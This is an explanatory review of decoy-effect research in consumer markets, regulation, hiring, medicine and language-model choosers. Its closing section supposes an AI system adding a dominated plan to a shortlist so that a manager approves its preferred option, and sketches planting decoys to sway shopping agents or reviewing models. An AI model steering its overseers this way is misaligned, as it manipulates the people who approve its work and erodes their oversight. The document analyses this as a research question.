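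The randomised experiment by Kato and colleagues included 8,578 creators who had two plans and no decoy. In November and December 2022, the researchers sent emails encouraging 7,584 of them to add a decoy, and sent nothing to the other 994. Only 4.4% of creators who got the emails added one, compared with 0.9% of those who didn't.

Only the emails were random, so comparing creators who added a decoy with those who didn't would bring back the original problem. Kato and colleagues instead used the difference between the emailed and non-emailed groups to estimate the effect on creators who added a decoy because of the email:

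effect of adding a decoy = difference in log sales between the groups ÷ difference in take-up

The difference in take-up was 0.035, so dividing by it multiplies any difference in sales by almost 29. The division is valid if the emails affected sales only by persuading creators to add decoys, but it also multiplies chance differences between the groups.

The table shows the estimates on the logarithmic scale. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

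| Creators, ranked by earlier sales | Observational estimate | Randomised estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 5.43 | −0.10 to 10.96 |
| First quarter | 0.95 | −2.27 | −8.73 to 4.19 |
| Middle half | 0.57 | 5.75 | 1.74 to 9.76 |
| Last quarter | 0.40 | 0.08 | −4.18 to 4.35 |

The overall estimate narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054). The paper reports a 5.7% increase in sales, based on the middle half of creators, but on a logarithmic scale an estimate of 5.75 means that sales became more than 300 times as high. The estimate for all creators implies a factor of about 230, and no subscription plan could plausibly produce either increase.

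Multiplying the effect of 5.43 by the take-up difference of 0.035 gives about 0.19, which means the emailed group's sales were about 21% higher on average, even though the emails persuaded only about one creator in 29 to add a decoy. The most likely explanation is that the groups differed by chance. The analysis included only 467 creators who got no email, and it compared sales in January 2023 without adjusting for what each creator had earned before. The emails might also have prompted creators to promote their pages or improve their rewards.

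The analysis excludes more than half of the creators because they had no sales before or after the emails. Excluding people because of what happened after the experiment began can undo the benefit of assigning them at random.

The pattern of sales doesn't look much like an attraction effect either. The estimated increase came from more subscribers, with no significant change in revenue per subscriber. An attraction effect should have raised revenue per subscriber by moving fans from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan. In a separate analysis limited to new customers and the original two plans, the average price paid rose among the middle half of creators (p = 0.049), but not among creators as a whole.

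Both zero and the observational estimate of 0.63 are well inside the experiment's interval for all creators, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the observational result. Kato and colleagues believed theirs was the first randomised field experiment on the attraction effect, but the larger experiment on the flight-booking site came out earlier and found no effect.

### Broadband packages and the regulator

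Decoys may be rare on shop shelves, but a company can easily add another package to its website. In August 2023, the British internet provider Plusnet offered one package that was identical to another but slower. *Decoy offers and consumer choice*, a report by the UK consumer group Which?, gives this example and found many such offers for broadband, as well as others for phone contracts, online games and gyms.

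Which? tested the effect on 4,036 broadband customers, mostly in June 2024. Participants first chose between pairs of packages until they settled on a speed and price. The next package up in speed and price, which they had usually just turned down, became the target. They then saw both packages again with a decoy between them. Some decoys cost the same as the target but were slower. Others, called "close" decoys, were much slower but only £1 a month cheaper.

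The main analysis covered 3,156 people, who each made two choices with a decoy present. They picked the target 17% of the time overall, 24% when they saw three packages including a dominated decoy, and 11% when they saw five including a close decoy. The target cost £36 to £120 a year more than their original choice.

These figures come from hypothetical choices, and they probably overstate the decoy's effect because nobody chose again without a decoy. Some people change their minds when they answer a similar question twice. The participants' first answers depended partly on which pair of packages they saw first, so their preferences were not very firm. In the three-package version, the original choice was also the cheapest option, so anyone who switched, for whatever reason, had to choose a more expensive one.

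The differences between the versions are more informative, because people changing their minds at random can't explain why dominated decoys worked better than close ones. The weaker result with five packages is harder to interpret, since people had other packages to switch to, including a cheaper one.

According to the consumer group Which?, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers decoys almost always harmful to consumers. The CMA's *Online choice architecture discussion paper* classifies 21 ways of designing online choices, in a taxonomy that the OECD reproduces. It treats "choice overload and decoys" as a single entry and marks it as usually or always harmful. It does not mark defaults and rankings this way, presumably because they can also help people. The CMA does not distinguish between deliberate and accidental uses of these practices, and it says the paper's examples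 are not statements of the law.

The classification is about whether a practice tends to be harmful, not how much harm it does. It could be right even if decoys affect very few people, because a package that is worse than another at the same price has little to offer anyone. The total harm depends on how many people change their choice and how much they lose. If a decoy really moved 17% of broadband customers to a package costing £36 to £120 more a year, the average cost would be about £6 to £20 per customer a year. If it moved only 1% to 2%, as in the wine study, the average cost would be 36p to £2.40.

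Even these sums are losses only if the more expensive option is a mistake. A household that regularly makes video calls may be better off with faster broadband. In the wine study, the larger shift was towards the cheaper wine, so dominated options may have saved some shoppers money. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1% to 2% towards the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over three months across the option sets they studied, a small sum for a large chain.

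The evidence from real purchases supports the CMA's concern about misleading menus better than it supports any particular estimate of the damage. None of the studies measured whether buyers regretted their choices or would have been happier with another option. They also can't show what happens to a company's reputation if customers notice the decoy and start to distrust the company.

Which? considered adding dominated decoys to the list of practices that the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 always treats as unfair. A ban would be fairly easy to enforce, but a company could get round it by making the decoy £1 cheaper. Banning close decoys as well would be harder to justify, because some people may want them. Participants chose close decoys almost twice as often as dominated ones. So Which? also wants Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to make companies that use decoys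 show that they are keeping their voluntary promises to treat customers fairly.

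## How preference strength, set size, suspicion and expertise limit a decoy

Shoppers rarely like two products exactly equally, but most experimenters choose their options to produce such a tie. When the target and competitor are tied, a slight influence can decide the choice, and neither choice is a mistake. A decoy does more harm if it can move people to an option that is worse for them.

### What the effect is worth in money

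Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), in *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect*, varied how good a deal the target was to find the point at which people stopped preferring it. In June 2011, 202 students in Jena, Germany, imagined buying paint to cover a fixed area. Each offer gave the price of a bucket and showed the area it would cover as a grey shape. The best offer had the lowest price per square metre, which students had to judge by eye. The decoy had the same shape and size as the target but a higher price. Students did 18 of these tasks and kept, in real money, whatever they hadn't spent in one task picked at random.

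Crosetto and Gaudeul then fitted a curve to the choices:

log odds of choosing the target = a + b × premium

The premium is the percentage by which the target is more profitable than the competitor, and it is negative when the target is less profitable. A student who ignores the decoy has a = 0, and so chooses the target and the competitor equally often when they are equally profitable. The estimates were a = 0.164 and b = 0.020. Setting the log odds to zero gives a premium of −a/b, or about −8%. The average across individual students was −8.02%, so the typical student chose the target at least half the time until it was 8% less profitable than the competitor. Excluding the 5.8% of choices that went to the decoy, the average was −14.9%.

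(The paper describes the target at this point both as 8% more expensive and as 8% less profitable. These are different amounts, since students kept what they did not spend, and the model uses profit.)

The decoy moved few choices. When the target and competitor were equally profitable, students picked the target 53.9% of the time, about 4 points above an even split. Cancelling that advantage took an 8% handicap because students were bad at spotting the better deal. Near the middle of the curve, making the target 1% less profitable lowered its share of choices by only half a percentage point. If the offers had listed prices per square metre, a much smaller handicap would probably have cancelled the same 4 points.

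Crosetto and Gaudeul say that students lost an average of 90 cents per choice out of about €11.40. That figure is simply 8% of the average payoff, and it overstates the loss. On their curve, a student picks a target that is 8% worse 50% of the time, but would still pick it about 46% of the time if a were zero. The decoy therefore causes an extra mistake in about one choice in 25. Each mistake costs around 90 cents, so the average loss is less than 4 cents per choice.

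### Gambles of unequal value

In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, George Farmer and three colleagues varied the gap in expected value (the probability of winning multiplied by the prize) between the target and the competitor. In the first experiment, the gambles had expected values between 8 and 17 points. The 42 people in the analysis showed an attraction effect when the target and competitor had equal expected values and when they were 3 points apart, but no significant effect at 6 or 9 points.

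The second experiment used percentage gaps. For example, a 12% chance of 83 points competed with a 24% chance of 42 points (almost the same value) or with a 29%, 48% or 96% chance of 42 points. One group saw the probabilities and prizes as coloured squares in a grid, and another read them in sentences. A third group judged the areas of rectangles whose sides matched the numbers in the gambles. Each person made 256 choices.

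The table shows the mirror-image effect divided by how much it varied between participants, calculated from the published test statistics. (The paper prints 0.91 for sentences with no gap, which does not match its own test statistic.)

| Gap in value or area | Grids | Sentences | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
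| 300% | 0.40 | −0.07 | −0.85 |

The effect persisted at a 20% gap in all three groups. The results at 100% and 300% are less certain, because the significant results for both kinds of gamble depended on excluding people who often chose the decoy. The large negative figure for rectangles comes from very few choices. People picked the largest rectangle 98.6% of the time, and in 31 of their 35 mistakes they chose the decoy when the target was the right answer.

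These results don't conflict with the 8% in the paint experiment. That experiment tested when the target would lose its majority, whereas Farmer and colleagues tested whether the decoy still had any influence. A decoy can change some people's choices well past the point where most people choose the competitor.

Farmer and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that the effect leads people to choose options of lower expected value. But the gambles were for imaginary points, and participants received a flat £7 or course credit whatever they chose.

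The decline as the gap widens fits both the idea that a decoy breaks ties and the informational account, in which the options' rankings are a clue to their value. If every order of value consistent with the rankings is equally likely, the target has a two-thirds chance of being worth more than the competitor. But someone who can see that the competitor is worth four times as much doesn't need that clue.

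The grid results may also help explain why some replications failed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found no attraction effect when a wheel showed the probability and a written figure gave the prize. The effect did appear in the grids, where coloured squares showed both. This supports the suggestion that a decoy works when the two attributes are presented in the same form, though the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

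Huber, Payne and Puto listed strong prior preferences among the conditions that inhibit the effect. Joel Huber also found no attraction effect in almost 4,000 choice sets from 586 practised respondents. Practice may have shown them how much they cared about each attribute, or it may have taught them to discard bad options quickly. Practice doesn't always prevent the effect, since Farmer's participants still showed it over 256 choices, although they never learned how any gamble turned out and the options were often close in value.

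### More decoys and longer lists

Real lists usually have more than three options. In *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) varied the number of decoys in one experiment and the number of options in another. The attraction effect remained significant in larger sets. Two decoys produced a stronger effect than one, but adding more weakened it.

The usual explanations, pairwise counting and range scaling, account for the first part of this result better than the second, because neither predicts a decline. In the laptop example, the target is at (8, 4), the competitor at (4, 8) and the decoys at (7, 3), (6, 2) and (5, 1). Under pairwise counting, each new decoy gives the target two more wins and the competitor one. The target leads 3 to 2 with one decoy, 5 to 3 with two and 7 to 4 with three, so its lead keeps growing. Range scaling also predicts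 growth here, because each decoy widens the range of battery life. It predicts no change if the new decoys are no worse than the first.

One possible reason for the decline is that a cluster of poor laptops makes the good one next to them look worse, as Brendl and colleagues suggested for logos. Another is that people become suspicious, because a single bad laptop could be there by accident but three bad ones just below the same model look planted.

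Marini and colleagues also found that decoys had less effect when the set included a compromise option, and that they could not steer people to that middle option. People who want a safe choice may already prefer it, leaving fewer for a decoy to attract. A seller with a typical range of basic, standard and premium models may therefore be unable to use a decoy to sell more of the standard one.

Dominance can be easier to see in a graph than in a long table. If a scatterplot shows speed along the bottom and battery life up the side, any laptop above and to the right of another dominates it. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested whether decoys work in scatterplots, which can show many options at once. Of their three online experiments, those about gyms and bets gave good evidence of an attraction effect.

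The other experiment, which used two existing datasets, neither found the effect nor ruled it out. An experimenter who designs a scatterplot can put every decoy on one side, but in real data the dominated options may lie below both leading candidates, and their influences could cancel out. Dimara and colleagues measured the combined effect using a mirror-image comparison rather than a comparison with the core set.

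### Suspicion of whoever made the list

People who notice a decoy may wonder why it is there. Bogard, Reiff and colleagues tested this in *Social inferences from choice context* (2024), which reports seven preregistered experiments with 3,328 people recruited online through Mechanical Turk.

| Setting | People | Measure | No decoy | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars online | 402 | Distrust of the seller, 1 to 9 | 3.41 | 4.57 |
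| Binoculars online | 402 | Would look at other sellers | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Paid trust game | 149 | Chosen as partner | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| Paid trust game | 150 | Money entrusted, out of 10 cents | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Internet plans | 552 | Distrust of the firm, 1 to 11 | 4.46 | 6.22 |
| Internet plans, second study | 797 | Trust in the firm, −7 to 7 | 1.09 | −1.49 |
| Investment firms | 490 | Firm chosen | 73.9% | 26.1% |
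| Investment firms, no trust rating | 788 in both conditions | Firm chosen | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Investment firms, both rated 4.87 out of 5 | 788 in both conditions | Firm chosen | 53.4% | 46.6% |

UCLA Anderson Review's *A Common Marketing Nudge Can Foster Consumer Distrust* points out that a firm can lose customers for its whole range this way. In the binoculars study, when participants had to say which pair they would buy from the seller, the decoy produced an attraction effect, raising the target's share from 72% to 84%. But the proportion willing to buy from the seller at all fell from 25.5% to 17%. If those buyers chose in the same proportions as everyone else, the target's sales would have fallen from about 18 to about 14 per 100 visitors.

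The purchase was imaginary, and asking about distrust immediately before asking about looking elsewhere may have made people suspicious. In the second investment study, participants chose a firm before being asked about trust, so the question could not have influenced their choice. They still avoided the firm with the bad option, though less strongly than in the first study.

The trust game used real money. Participants first saw work offers from two people. Both offered 2 minutes of work for 10 cents and 5 minutes for 25 cents, and one also offered 6 minutes for 20 cents. Participants then decided how much of another 10 cents to entrust to these people. Whatever they sent would grow tenfold, and the recipient could return any amount of it.

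Bogard and colleagues attribute the lower trust to the dominated offer, but that offer was also greedy. Each minute of work earned 10 cents for the two to share, so the first two offers split the money equally, while the third gave the worker 20 cents out of 60. Anyone who saw this had a good reason to expect less back in the trust game, whether or not they cared about dominance. (The offers came from two real people, so the result could also reflect the particular pair.)

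The internet plans provide a better test of dominance itself. Adding a third plan that was more expensive but faster left distrust at 4.17, slightly lower than with two plans. Adding one that was more expensive and slower raised it to 6.22. People therefore objected to the bad plan rather than to a longer or pricier list. Many had evidently worked out how a decoy is supposed to work. In the group that saw the decoy, 63% thought the firm wanted customers to choose the target, and 25% thought it wanted them to choose the decoy.

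A decoy reduced trust less when it had an innocent explanation. In the second study of internet plans, one group saw the target at a temporary discount, with the old price crossed out. The target beat the third plan only because of the discount, and trust averaged 1.04, almost the same as without a decoy. Another group saw a third plan that was trivially faster than the target but much more expensive. Trust fell by 0.86 points, compared with 2.58 for the strict decoy, so a seller could avoid most of the suspicion by making the decoy slightly better on one attribute.

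A good reputation helped too, but it changed choices more than opinions. When people were told that an independent survey had rated both investment firms excellent, they chose between them almost evenly. They still trusted the firm with the bad plan 0.43 points less on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 points less without the ratings.

The investment studies probably exaggerate how many customers a firm would lose. Both firms offered the same two good plans, so customers gave up nothing by avoiding one firm, and even a slight doubt could decide their choice. The bad plan was also worse than both of the others, so it gave no reason to prefer either. These studies show that a pointless option can damage trust, but they don't test a decoy that favours a target.

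People must also notice an option's flaw before it can make them suspicious. In another study, with 379 people, one of a bank's credit cards was a bad deal because of a $90 annual fee hidden in a footnote. Trust fell, and the share of people who decided to look elsewhere rose by 9 percentage points. These averages include anyone who missed the footnote, so Bogard and colleagues suggest that hiding a flaw can backfire even more among people who find it.

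Dominated options are common in some markets. Bogard and colleagues cite research on health insurance which found that about half of the firms offering both high- and low-deductible plans include one that costs more than another without ever covering more. They expect less distrust where many independent sellers supply the options, as on a ticket resale site, or where people know that a random or algorithmic process sets the prices, but they have not tested either idea. No one knows whether firms with decoys treat customers worse in other ways, which would justify the distrust.

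### Doctors choosing drugs

Knowing what matters in their field might help professionals resist decoys, but the evidence is mixed. Frequent buyers in the supermarket wine study hardly responded to decoys. In *Are More Options Always Better?* (Schwartz and Chapman, 1999), 40 internal medicine residents were asked to choose drugs for patients with depression, sinusitis and vaginitis. Some versions of each case offered two drugs, while others added a decoy that was worse in every way than one of them, the target, but not than the other. The residents were more likely to choose the target when the decoy was there.

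The study is small, with only 120 decisions. If half involved a decoy and every decision were independent, a difference would have to reach about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The study can therefore detect only large effects, and its estimate could easily be too high. The participants were also doctors in training. The experiment is good evidence that medical knowledge doesn't make people immune to decoys, but it can't show how much protection comes from experience.

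Extra treatment options can influence doctors in other ways. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, 72% of family physicians prescribed a drug for a patient with osteoarthritis when there was one drug to consider, but only 53% did when there were two. Some doctors apparently prescribed neither because it was hard to choose between them. *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions*, by Dumas, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the general pattern that health professionals choose an option more often when it is offered alongside two alternatives that are similar to each other than when it is offered alongside just one of them.

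That violates regularity, but in the opposite direction to a decoy: adding an option close to one treatment makes doctors more likely to choose the other. The difference may depend on whether they can easily see that the added drug is worse. If they can, they have an argument for choosing the target. Otherwise they face a hard choice between two similar drugs, which they can avoid by choosing the competitor.

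This pattern may not be dependable either. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that compared offering doctors one suitable alternative with offering two or more. In *More options, more action* (2025), Jason Collins, one of the researchers, presents the result as contradicting the 1995 finding. All the alternatives were appropriate treatments, so the trial did not test decoys.

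### Choosing job candidates

*Social Decoys* reports seven experiments on hiring with 6,312 people. The participants were Mechanical Turk users rather than recruiters, so the experiments don't test professional expertise, even though hiring is a professional decision. The paper identifies only one earlier direct test, a 1996 study in which Highhouse varied candidates' interview and promotability ratings. He found an attraction effect, and found that candidates who were no longer available also affected choices.

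In the new experiments, participants imagined hiring a strategy consultant for their boss. One candidate was warmer and the other was more competent, with warmth shown in hearts and competence in stars. The decoy scored slightly lower than its target on both traits. Participants rated how likely they were to hire each candidate from 1 to 7. The first three experiments included about 800 people each.

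| Candidates | Target | Rating without decoy | Rating with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first experiment | Warm | 4.73 | 5.13 |
| Men, first experiment | Competent | 5.67 | 5.90 |
| Men, second experiment | Warm | 5.24 | 5.53 |
| Men, second experiment | Competent | 5.78 | 5.89 |
| Women | Warm | 5.46 | 5.52 |
| Women | Competent | 5.72 | 5.98 |

The target's rating rose in all six comparisons, by about 0.2 points on average, but only the first increase remained significant after correction for multiple tests. *Social Decoys* concludes that decoys mainly help candidates who go against stereotype, such as warm men and competent women. The table fits a simpler explanation just as well, that decoys help every candidate slightly and the rows differ by chance. In the first experiment, for example, the gains of 0.40 and 0.23 are too close to tell apart statistically.

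Hiring depends on which candidate ranks first, so the gap between candidates matters more than either rating. In the second experiment, the competent man led by 0.54 points without a decoy. Adding the warm man's decoy also lowered the competent man's rating, to 5.46, which put the warm man narrowly ahead. Among the women, the competent candidate's decoy widened her lead from 0.26 to 0.82 points, mostly because the warm candidate's rating fell. Neither drop in rating was significant after correction.

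The procedure may have strengthened the decoy's effect, because participants always rated the decoy before the other two candidates. The researchers chose this order so that the decoy would serve as an anchor. A mediocre first candidate can make later ones look better, but this should help the competitor as well as the target, so it doesn't explain why competitors sometimes did worse when a decoy was present. The first experiment also asked what hourly rate participants would pay each candidate, and the decoys had no effect on those rates. The researchers later called this a poor measure, since a third applicant suggests a larger supply of consultants and so lower pay for all of them.

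Later experiments in the series reproduced a decoy's effect without a third candidate by changing how much participants saw of each attribute. Showing warmth and competence equally often significantly reduced the bias between the two candidates. This fits the accumulation models, in which a decoy works by drawing attention to the target's strengths.

### Professionals who have to explain themselves

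Doctors and managers often have to defend their decisions. Simonson's students were more susceptible to decoys when they expected to justify their choices to others, so accountability might make professionals easier to influence with a decoy. But a doctor usually knows what colleagues would approve of, and when a clinical guideline clearly favours the competitor, the guideline is a stronger defence than the decoy.

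Redelmeier and Shafir made a similar point about their own results in a 1995 Stanford University News Service release. They described such influences as often mild in medicine, where some decisions are straightforward and doctors can consult colleagues, patients and published research. The release also includes a suggestion that doctors name their second choice and confirm that the first is better. This check works against a decoy only if the second choice is the competitor. A doctor who names the decoy will find that the target is better but will not learn whether it is the right drug.

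## What decoys do when the chooser is a language model

Language models now pick products for shoppers, rank job applicants and grade other models' answers. If decoys work on these models, a seller could plant one for a shopping agent, and an AI system could add a bad proposal to its list to sway the model reviewing the list.

Decoys may work on language models because the models learn from text that people wrote, and so may reproduce human patterns of choice without sharing their causes. Some explanations of the attraction effect rely on the limited firing rates of neurons or on the fear of criticism, and neither obviously applies to a program.

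### Recognising the worse option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. The models saw each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability in every pair. The researchers could read the probabilities directly for seven of the models, and those seven favoured the better portfolio in all 1,260 comparisons, whichever one came first.

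Huber, Payne and Puto suggested that some replications failed because people did not see that the target dominated the decoy. These models reliably identified the dominant option, at least when given two options with two numbers each.

Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, like a laptop that scores (3, 3) beside the ones at (8, 4) and (4, 8). This is not a true decoy, because it gives no reason to prefer either of the original options. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, it should leave the odds between them unchanged. The researchers scored each model on how nearly this was true:

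score = 2 / (1 + f)

Here f is the factor by which the odds changed, in either direction. A score of 1 means the odds did not change, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Half of the models scored about 0.5 or lower.

These scores overstate the problem. If a model's odds of choosing one portfolio over the other fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1, it scores only 0.18, even though its probability of choosing the favourite falls only from 99.9% to 99.0%. Models with strong preferences therefore tend to score badly. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly strong preferences, the scores fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. They report that the order of preference stayed fairly stable and that the shifts affect choices only when two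 options are nearly tied.

Chance also lowers some of the scores. The researchers had to estimate the probabilities for the OpenAI and Anthropic models from repeated answers, 50 for each three-option menu, so the estimates would differ somewhat even if the third portfolio had no influence. This doesn't apply to Gemma or Llama, whose probabilities they read directly. For all twelve models, the scores leave out which of the two portfolios gained, so they can't show whether there was attraction or repulsion.

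Training can reduce this sensitivity. One version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 after the researchers trained it only to match a chosen attitude to risk. Another version scored 0.95 after training that also penalised changes in the odds when a dominated portfolio appeared.

### Choosing a phone

*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested a decoy meant to favour one option in scenarios including buying a phone, hiring and planning a holiday. In the phone scenario, phones A and B had the same price, but A had more memory and B had a better battery. Phone C, the decoy, had A's memory and was supposed to have an even weaker battery than A.

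They also told the models to adopt one of five personality traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, to see whether this changed the effect. The first four columns of figures below come from prompts that didn't assign a trait.

| Model | Target without decoy | Target with decoy | Change in points | Chose the decoy | Change with a personality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 37.1% | +3.6 | 6.2% | +5.2 to +22.8 |
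| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 20.4% | −38.5 | 0% | −20.1 to −6.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.0% | 42.8% | +12.8 | 0% | −14.7 to +13.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.7% | 59.0% | +10.3 | 1.1% | +2.1 to +24.9 |

Taken at face value, the results show an attraction effect that violates regularity in three of the models, and a repulsion effect in GPT-4o-mini that is larger than any found in people. The personality prompts greatly changed the size of the effect, and prompting Llama 3 70B to be neurotic reversed it.

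The phone scenario was a poor test of dominance, however. The original phones cost $800 or $900, and the decoy cost $600, $850 or $1,000, so it was sometimes the cheapest. Phone A's battery capacity was 3,000 or 4,000 mAh and the decoy's was 2,500 or 3,500, so the decoy sometimes had the better battery even though the prompt described it as worse. If He and Liu combined these values equally often, phone A dominated the decoy in only 9 of the 24 combinations. The printed template also labels the third phone "Phone C (Decoy)". If that label reached the models, it could have led them to avoid the phone or to draw on training text about decoys.

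Collecting many answers doesn't solve this. He and Liu generated at least 1,000 scenarios for each bias they studied, but they did so by putting different values into a few templates. They also set the models to always give their most probable answer. A quirk in one template could therefore affect hundreds of answers in the same way.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios and measured how evenly each model divided its choices between them, with 1 meaning an even split. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 0.09 with the standard prompt and 0.72 when the same numbers appeared in a compact format. Testing it with only one of these prompts would have given a misleading impression of the model.

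### Order effects that look like decoy effects

The template listed the phones in the order target, competitor, decoy, and He and Liu report no test of other orders. Adding the decoy therefore moved the competitor from last place to the middle. If GPT-4o-mini tends to pick the first of two options but the middle one of three, the target would lose share whatever the third phone was like. Hasan and colleagues tested people with consumer goods and also found this order the least favourable to the target.

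Order influences choices most when the options are nearly tied, which is also when a decoy should have the most influence. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14% of the comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Most decoy experiments rely on such near-ties, so they are especially prone to order effects.

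Studies of AI shopping agents have found even larger order effects. In the main experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between only two products, so there was no decoy. Viewing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 percentage points more likely to choose it and Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely. Among people who faced the same choices, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

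Showing every option equally often in every position prevents an order effect from being mistaken for a decoy effect, but it can hide that a model is choosing by position. A model that always picks the first option will choose the target and the competitor equally often, with or without a decoy. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that this can look like indifference. Their experiments offered only two products, but the problem is the same with three. An experimenter who reports only the average would conclude that the decoy had no effect, when the model may never have compared the options.

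Asking a model for reasons before it answers doesn't reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their thinking first, the preference for one position became stronger in all four. In one model, the preferred position also switched from the first to the second.

### Adding labels to a decision model

The most careful test of added options used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, registered their hypotheses and fixed their analysis code before measuring anything. They made almost 300,000 calls to the model and showed it each three-option list in all six orders.

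Jev sorted short texts from three collections, two of requests to banks and digital assistants and one of news stories. For each text, the researchers offered Jev two labels, the correct one and the wrong one it had rated highest, and then added a third. Because Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, the researchers also repeated calls and subtracted this variation from their estimates of how far the odds moved.

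The table shows how often Jev's top choice changed across all the banking texts, and how the odds of the correct label over the wrong one changed. The odds are converted from the published logarithms and cover the banking and assistant texts on which Jev gave both labels at least a 5% probability.

| Added label | Top choice changed | Change in odds, new label last | Change in odds, new label first |
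|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 5.6% | +5% | −1% |
| Random, from the same collection | 5.8% | +3% | +5% |
| Similar to the correct label | 5.3% | +1% | +11% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 5.4% | +10% | +20% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 14.7% | +43% | +77% |

Among the banking texts on which both labels were in contention, the top choice changed in 14% to 16% of cases for the first four kinds of label and in 31% for the paraphrase. Some of these changes are noise, since repeating an identical call changed the top choice about 1% of the time. Rajput and colleagues also counted a change if it occurred in either of two orders, which made chance changes more likely to be counted. But similarity can't explain most of the changes, because an unrelated label changed the top choice just as often as a similar one.

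Similarity did affect which way the odds moved. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer moved Jev's odds 10% in favour of the correct answer, so the new label took probability from the wrong answer. Tversky's similarity hypothesis predicts this, whereas an attraction effect would have made the wrong answer more popular.

A label similar to the correct answer did not significantly hurt it, which seems to contradict this, but a small loss may have been masked because even unrelated labels moved the odds slightly towards the correct answer when they came last. Comparing lists with a label similar to the correct answer to lists with one similar to the wrong answer removes this general shift. The odds of the correct answer were about 9% lower when the added label was similar to it, or about 7% lower if the added label came first. Near an even split, the difference is only about 2 percentage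 points, but in the opposite direction to an attraction effect.

The paraphrase resembles the second Beethoven recording, which takes sales from the first but not from Debussy. Adding it barely lowered the average probability of the correct label, from 65.6% to 64.0%. That probability would have fallen to about 49% if Jev had given the paraphrase as much weight as the original and kept the odds between the two original labels fixed. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability the two received together.

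### Sorting texts and weighing attributes

These results don't show that a decoy would fail on Jev. None of the added labels was a dominated option, and Rajput and colleagues leave dominated options to future work. Suppose a customer asks when a new bank card will arrive, and the labels are "card delivery time" and "lost card". Adding "stolen card" gives Jev an option similar to "lost card", but not one dominated by it, as the (7, 3) laptop is by the (8, 4) one, because "stolen card" would be the right label for a different message.

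A classification task also has a correct answer, which the text usually makes clear. Jev gave both labels at least a 5% probability on only about a quarter of the texts. In the laptop example, no fact about the laptops settles whether speed matters more than battery life, so a comparison with a third laptop might affect the choice. People, too, often move away from an option when someone adds a similar one that is about as good. Jev's response to similar labels therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a table of speeds and battery ratings.

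The experiment shows that Jev's relative preference between two options depends on what else is on the list, which an attraction effect requires. This dependence grew as the list got longer. With 253 unrelated labels added to the original two, the odds between those two typically changed by a factor of almost three, and on average they moved against the correct answer. The unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, but accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

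Rajput and colleagues found a way to prevent this. They asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, and the ratios between the labels' scores then stayed almost the same whatever the other labels were. A decoy should have little influence on a model that judges each option separately. But choosing the label with the highest score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the whole list.

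## How far an AI could shift a human overseer by adding options

A company asks an AI system to plan the replacement of its payroll software. The system offers three plans, and a manager has to approve one.

| Plan | Cost | Risk of a failed payday | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 4% | 6 weeks |
| B | $70,000 | 1% | 6 weeks |
| C | $45,000 | 5% | 7 weeks |

Plan A dominates plan C, but plan B does not, because C is $25,000 cheaper than B. So C is a decoy, A is its target and B is the competitor. If every figure is accurate and the company could carry out any of the three plans, a rule against false statements would not stop the system from adding plan C.

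A rule against misleading people might prohibit adding decoys. Offering a shortlist usually implies that every option on it is worth considering, and someone who can choose plan A has little reason to consider plan C if it is clearly worse. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because an honest planner also proposes some plans that turn out to be worse than others.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI adds decoys to a list and a human overseer chooses from it, so the estimates below are inferences from experiments on other kinds of choice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists the decoy effect, alongside defaults and selective information, as one way generative AI might steer people, and calls for more research on how AI interfaces affect behaviour. Its example is a recommendation that differs greatly from what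 the user likes, which need not be a decoy.

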